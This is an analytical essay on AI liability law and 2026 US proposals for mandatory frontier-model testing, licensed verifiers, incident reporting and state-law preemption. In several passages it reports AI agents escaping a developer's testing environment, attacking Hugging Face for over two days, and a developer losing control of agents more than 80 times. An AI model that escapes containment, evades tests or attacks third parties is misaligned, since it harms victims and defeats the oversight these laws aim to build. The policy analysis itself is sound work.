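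The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a precedent in nuclear power. It required American plant operators to buy insurance and limited their liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the limit. The limit made insurance available, and the industry's insurance and shared pool can now provide about $16 billion. Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst cases too. A scheme like Price-Anderson compensates victims of medium-sized accidents. But its limit on liability deliberately lowers W in the model, which leaves the developer with no financial reason to study how to prevent the largest accidents.

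### Europe's two directives

The European Union considered two laws that would make it easier to sue over AI, and adopted one. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would have helped victims prove their cases, but it would still have relied on negligence, which gives companies only a weak incentive to do new research.

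The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if it was not at fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If a case is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume either point once the victim has shown that it is likely.

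The directive keeps a state-of-the-art defence, though member states may exclude it in some circumstances. The defence now depends on what was discoverable while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, as well as on the day it went on sale. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls it throughout, so it probably cannot rely on what people knew at launch. This gives the company a reason to keep studying its model after release, which the old defence did not.

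Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim. The directive should therefore give developers more reason to prevent everyday harms to users, but it does little about attacks on businesses, and it does not help victims of a disaster if the damages exceed what the developer can pay.

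### American bills and lawsuits

Members of the US Congress have proposed both increasing and reducing developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal liability framework for AI products. According to the Center for Humane Technology, users of any age could sue developers for harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers who publish technical information about their models from some lawsuits over use by professionals such as doctors. That would produce disclosure, but a developer that had already published would save nothing in damages by making its model safer. A 2025 Rhode Island bill was closer to Weil's approach and proposed strict liability for some harms to people who were not using the AI themselves.

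State attorneys general have sued under existing laws. In early 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI in the first state case against an AI chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Ten states had sued OpenAI by the end of November.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main accusation | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI ignored safety warnings and released a harmful chatbot | Product liability, negligence, deceptive practices |
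| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | October | OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children | Mainly consumer protection |
| California | November | OpenAI tested dangerous agents without adequate safeguards | Public nuisance, unfair competition |

Florida's suit comes closest to the economic model. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also seeks a court order changing how the company collects data from children under 13. Product liability for a faulty design is less strict than it sounds in many American courts, which require the victim to show that a reasonable safer design existed. If nobody has done the research to find one, the victim may lose, so this test can weaken the incentive to do that research, much as a state-of-the-art defence can.

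The October suits are mostly about what OpenAI told the public. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety and cite, among other things, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. As under SB 53, a company's easiest response to such a claim is to promise less. Iowa also made a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

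Settlements can still be large enough to matter. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its safety measures to settle with nearly every state over harm to children on its social networks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That sum is 18,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI told Levy that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Bloomberg Government reports that some chatbot companies have already changed their practices to prepare for investigations, though these changes may not involve new research.

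California's suit is the most relevant to frontier safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove its accusations. If it wins, a court could fine OpenAI and order it to remove the danger, which might force the company to develop better containment methods than it has today.

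The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also makes the economic argument for liability, that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

### Who caused the harm?

A company that expects to escape blame sometimes will ignore part of the harm even if it can afford the damages. If victims can prove the cause in only half of all cases, the company's expected damages fall by half. In the $100 billion catastrophe example, its gain from the research would shrink from $100 million to $50 million.

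Weil thinks many harms from AI will be easier to trace than the effects of a particular power station's carbon emissions. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, because investigators could link it to OpenAI's agents. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is much harder, since the company can blame illness, family trouble or other websites. An attacker with a biological weapon might have used several chatbots and a textbook, and a modified open-weight model may leave its developer no record of its use.

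Some harms have no realistic defendant. In Weil's example, a company publishes an open model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up with OpenAI, and OpenAI then hurries and releases something dangerous. No court would hold the company that published the open model responsible, so Weil accepts that open models may need direct regulation.

Better records would help in the traceable cases. If a law requires companies to save transcripts, and courts may presume that a company's system caused the harm when the company has lost or deleted them, a developer cannot improve its legal position by keeping poor logs. Europe's presumptions for complex cases also ease the claimant's burden of proof.

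### Lawsuits and secrecy

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage safety research. Lawyers already warn companies about writing down dangers. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues that companies will avoid the research itself if the results could be used against them in an injury case.

California's case against OpenAI illustrates the conflict between defending a lawsuit and sharing safety information. The state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Any company facing a lawsuit has a reason to say little, but other developers could use the details of more than 80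 escapes to secure their own tests. The longer the case lasts, the longer they may have to wait. However, without the state's investigation, the public might never have learned that there were more than 80.

Strict liability should reduce the problem, because a victim does not have to prove what the company knew. An internal report on a danger then does the company less legal harm and may help it prevent the next accident. But punitive damages for uncompensated risk would make the problem worse. An engineer who wrote that a model had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe would give the victims' lawyers the most important number in the case. A legislature that wanted such damages would therefore have to require every large developer to estimate the risk by a stated method.

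## The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing in the United States

Liability and disclosure laws let a company release a model that no outsider has tested. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to change this. The proposals differ on who would run the tests, what results a model would need, who could stop a release, and who would pay to develop testing methods that do not exist yet.

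### Claude Mythos and the Fable 5 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a change in Washington afterwards. For months the White House had dismissed the security risks of AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation and safety, and considered requiring developers to get a licence before release, as drug companies must. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, gave Mythos as her reason for joining the Republican Jay Obernolte on a federal AI bill.

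On 12 June the government went further and used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

People disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind the order was, but Bullock's main complaint holds either way. The government seemed to be caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no fair process for contesting the decision. Dean Ball had warned during the debate over SB 1047 that a government under threat tends to lash out, and the order looks like a mild example.

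The order also changed the debate over whether a testing law was premature. The federal government had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market overnight without a law on AI safety. Since the government already had the power to block models, Congress could only decide whether to write rules for using it.

### The voluntary tests

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the draft. It says Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns.

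The order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The National Security Agency leads the programme, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no new duties for companies.

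Three months later, the public still did not know how the reviews worked. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House had given a handful of companies an outline and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the full framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), several groups asked the president to publish the framework.

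Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them. But other researchers cannot criticise or improve a method they have never seen, so the programme may teach the government a good deal about frontier models while adding little to the science everyone else relies on.

### Four plans for a federal law

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as the order. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not stop a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

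Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act at almost the same time. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and the power to license private auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. Bullock thought it the best federal framework anyone had introduced, but could not find a clear statement of what would happen if an auditor found the precautions inadequate. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

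Anthropic published its own plan eight days after OpenAI's. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's own risk assessment. Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models, but it offers legislators a range of options instead of one design.

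On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and one sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

| Plan | Who tests | Standard | Who can block a release | Who pays for new methods |
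|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Unpublished | Nobody, under the order itself | The government |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release, certified private assessors periodically | Methods that CAISI develops with industry and others | Nobody | The government, including grants to assessors |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private auditors | Rules that CAISI would write | Nobody, as far as the draft makes clear | The government, through CAISI's $100 million a year |
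| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | No significant risk of catastrophe after safeguards | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The government or a common industry fund |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Mostly developers, through the verifiers' fees |

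### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California's law does, and places more duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed verifier.

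The verifier's job is harder than the auditor's, because it must judge whether the framework is good enough. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the process:

1. An organisation that wants a licence proposes the tests and methods it would use. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department decides whether they are adequate.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
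3. At least every six months, the verifier reports any weaknesses and recommends corrections to the developer and the under secretary.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. This procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would probably prevent another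 improvised order like the one against Fable 5. A future government might still use an export control and argue that it served some other purpose.

The bill is weaker in less urgent cases. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to answer its verifier, but later regulations would determine when the developer must make the corrections.

The verifier's standard is also hard to apply. Under it, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, so an honest verifier could reach either conclusion. Many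 people would also object to a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, however useful the model.

To avoid California's trouble with incident reports, the bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified. The framework Anthropic wrote a month before the attack became public largely repeats California's narrower definition and might not have covered the attack.

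The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train, some will fall below the thresholds, and only Congress will be able to extend the law to them. Anthropic anticipates this problem and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense.

### The missing methods and testers

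Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan found that its most important duties depend on methods and organisations that do not yet exist. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even for cyber and biological weapons, testers have not agreed on how to evaluate a model's abilities. The blueprint also requires yearly outside audits, although hardly anyone is qualified to do them.

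OpenAI acknowledges much of this, since it asks CAISI to develop the methods and certify the assessors. Khan criticizes the blueprint for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of duties, when some steps will take years and must come before the others. Settling definitions alone can take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

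The deadline for CAISI makes the problem worse. If CAISI had 60 days for each evaluation and enough staff for three at a time, and five companies submitted models in the same week, two models could go on sale untested. A company with something to hide would then have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busy. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late, instead of automatically allowing the sale. She thinks $100 million a year would go furthest on computing, because running tests is much cheaper than training a model. Hiring experts is harder, because AI companies can pay them far more.

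The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of testers differently. A very large developer would not need a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one able to take on the work. This avoids imposing a duty that nobody can fulfil, but the bill sets no final date, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. The European Commission proposed a similar link between its high-risk rules and technical standards, but included a latest possible date.

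Officials would also have only 180 days after the bill became law to set minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments. Europe's standards committee has spent much longer on standards for the accuracy of hiring software, which is probably easier to measure than the risk of losing control of an AI system.

### Overriding state law first

Most of these plans would override, or preempt, some state laws. Companies want a single set of rules, and a federal agency has more money and expertise than a state. But Khan warns that Congress can abolish state laws in a day, while the federal system to replace them may take years to build. If preemption comes first, developers could spend those years under neither the state laws nor a federal system. California's law is modest, but it is already in force, and OpenAI has had to answer a complaint under it.

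The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Bullock expected courts to read this phrase broadly, citing a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The ban applied to sales, but the court ruled that it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. Similarly, a state rule on how companies may use chatbots with children could fail in court if a company could obey it only by training the chatbot differently.

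He was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a three-year ban would have blocked the most likely source of stronger rules as models became more dangerous. He therefore thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, although he admired its federal provisions.

The FRONTIER Act limits preemption to transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and it protects state laws on children and on how businesses use AI. That removes much of Bullock's objection. Khan's concern about timing remains, because the main federal duties begin at least a year after the bill becomes law and the sponsors' summary mentions no similar delay for preemption. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

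Anthropic sets stricter conditions than OpenAI for letting federal law preempt state laws. It opposes preemption unless Congress passes rules at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and it says that obeying federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

### Better tests or better evidence of danger?

In 2024 Anthropic opposed most penalties imposed before harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. In June 2026 its chief executive asked for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Developers would have to submit to outside tests, and the government could block or reverse a release.

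Amodei attributes the change to the arrival of the danger. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, most people saw AI as another consumer app. Mythos then showed that models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and he expects biological risks, and perhaps loss of control, to follow soon.

That explains why a law is more urgent, but his 2024 argument was mostly about whether anyone knew what a law should require. At the time, he contrasted AI with mature industries such as aerospace. He now wants to regulate AI like aerospace, but he does not claim that testing a model has become as reliable as testing an aircraft. Anthropic's own framework calls evaluating frontier AI a "young" discipline and says there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators.

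The tests had improved in places, but much less than the evidence of danger had. By 2026 government testers could have a model attempt a simulated break-in at a company, which measures its hacking ability much better than exam questions do. However, Anthropic's biology tests had become less conclusive, and its pre-release tests had given no warning of the break-ins it disclosed a month after Amodei's essay.

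Whether this undermines his proposal depends on the standard for blocking a model, which his essay describes in two ways. In one passage, the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety". In another, it should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. Under the first standard, the developer would have to show that a model is safe, which current tests cannot do for catastrophic risks. Under the second, someone would have to show that the model is dangerous, which is sometimes possible with current tests. This standard is workable now, at least for cyberattacks, but it would let through a model whose dangers nobody had found.

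Anthropic's framework mostly follows the second version. An agency could act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place, or if the required evaluation was missing, biased or too rushed. The grounds concerning the evaluation itself are the most practical part of the proposal, because a regulator can tell that an evaluator had only three days with a model without knowing how dangerous the model is.

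Amodei wants protection against political favouritism, a reasonable concern after the Fable order. One option in the framework would therefore bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. A lenient evaluator could then prevent the agency from blocking a dangerous model, unless the agency could show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access.

### Licensed private auditors

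The idea of licensing private evaluators owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, who called it "regulatory markets". The government chooses an outcome, such as a low risk of catastrophe. Private regulators develop ways to achieve and check it, and the government licenses those whose methods look good enough. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. In theory, the government doesn't need to know the best test, because the private regulators compete to find it.

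The system could pay for some of the missing science. If six developers each paid a verifier $20 million a year, the total would be $120 million, more than the Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI. A verifier can also win customers by inventing a faster or cheaper test. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, so a verifier that expects officials to enforce this rule has to keep doing research.

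But developers may prefer lenient verifiers. Suppose a strict verifier charges $20 million and often finds problems that delay a release by a month, which costs the developer $300 million. A lenient one charges $40 million and rarely finds anything. The lenient verifier is a better deal for the developer, even at twice the price. Bullock expects that under Illinois's law, auditors will compete by lowering their standards, because developers pay them and the state has no explicit power to make detailed rules for them. He thinks a federal agency with rule-making power could prevent this.

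The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

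These protections depend on somebody noticing the mistake. A careless AI verifier could approve risky models for years before a catastrophe exposed it, whereas a crash soon exposes a careless aircraft inspector. If officials can't test models themselves, they will seldom know that a verifier was wrong. Few organisations would take the job without some protection from lawsuits, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct, so carelessness alone would not make them liable.

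Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and proposes a better solution. Officials could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and, at least in the most important cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay them. The strict verifier in the example above would then lose nothing by finding a problem. This would remove some of the competition that was supposed to make private regulators inventive, so the ratings would have to reward new methods as well as toughness.

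Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the testing first and gradually hand it over to private assessors if good ones emerge. Khan is sympathetic to government testing because there are only about five leading developers, and she doubts that frontier AI yet involves too much work for officials to do themselves, which is when private assessors make sense. Government testers would also have easier access to the secret information about weapons that some evaluations need.

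This seems the safer order, although the early years would depend on CAISI's ability to hire. Officials who have tested models themselves would also be better at judging which private methods to license.

### From testing to pacing

In autumn 2026 the debate moved from testing finished models to slowing the development of new ones. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly manage the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

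Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, could notice things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as irregular activity or how staff respond to a warning. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it when the findings become awkward.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five principles:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
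- speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI
- pacing the frontier as a whole

Under the outline, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

The speed limits require measurements that Khan found missing. A fixed waiting period requires fewer of them than a limit on the pace of AI research, because it is easy to check whether 60 days have passed. But someone would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last. Developers would have a reason to release many small improvements, each just below that threshold, so the law would need to count their combined effect.

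### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios reported in December that Sacks, who still advises Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. There are grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic would help shape the rules it has to follow and said in June that it would put substantial money behind its legislative proposals. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call to slow down, but their support does not refute the charge, because established companies could all gain from keeping newcomers out.

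Supporters can reply that the proposals mostly exempt newcomers. Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. OpenAI says the law should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan answers that OpenAI asserts this protection without building it into the plan, and that audits could work like a tollbooth for a start-up about to enter the top group. If a yearly audit cost $10 million, a developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years would spend about 3% of its AI budget on it, compared with 0.03% for a company that spends $30 billion a year.

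Parts of Anthropic's plan do not fit the accusation well. A company that wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for state laws to stay in force and for lawsuits to continue. A waiting period for much stronger models would also hurt the leading developer most, since its rivals could use the time to catch up. But it might suit a leader that feared being overtaken by a rival with faster research, so it does not prove good faith.

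Regulatory capture is more likely in the design of the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of self-improving AI together with developers, who would also supply much of the data. Khan argues that whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. Officials need the companies' expertise, so she proposes that officials publish the methods, ask independent researchers to check them and make the final decision themselves. Immature science makes capture easier because the companies being tested know more about testing than anyone else. Public funding for independent research would reduce this advantage, whichever bill passes.

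### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No federal testing law has passed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

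Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. That could help a testing bill, and the FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties. But Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order that set up the voluntary tests, opens with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".
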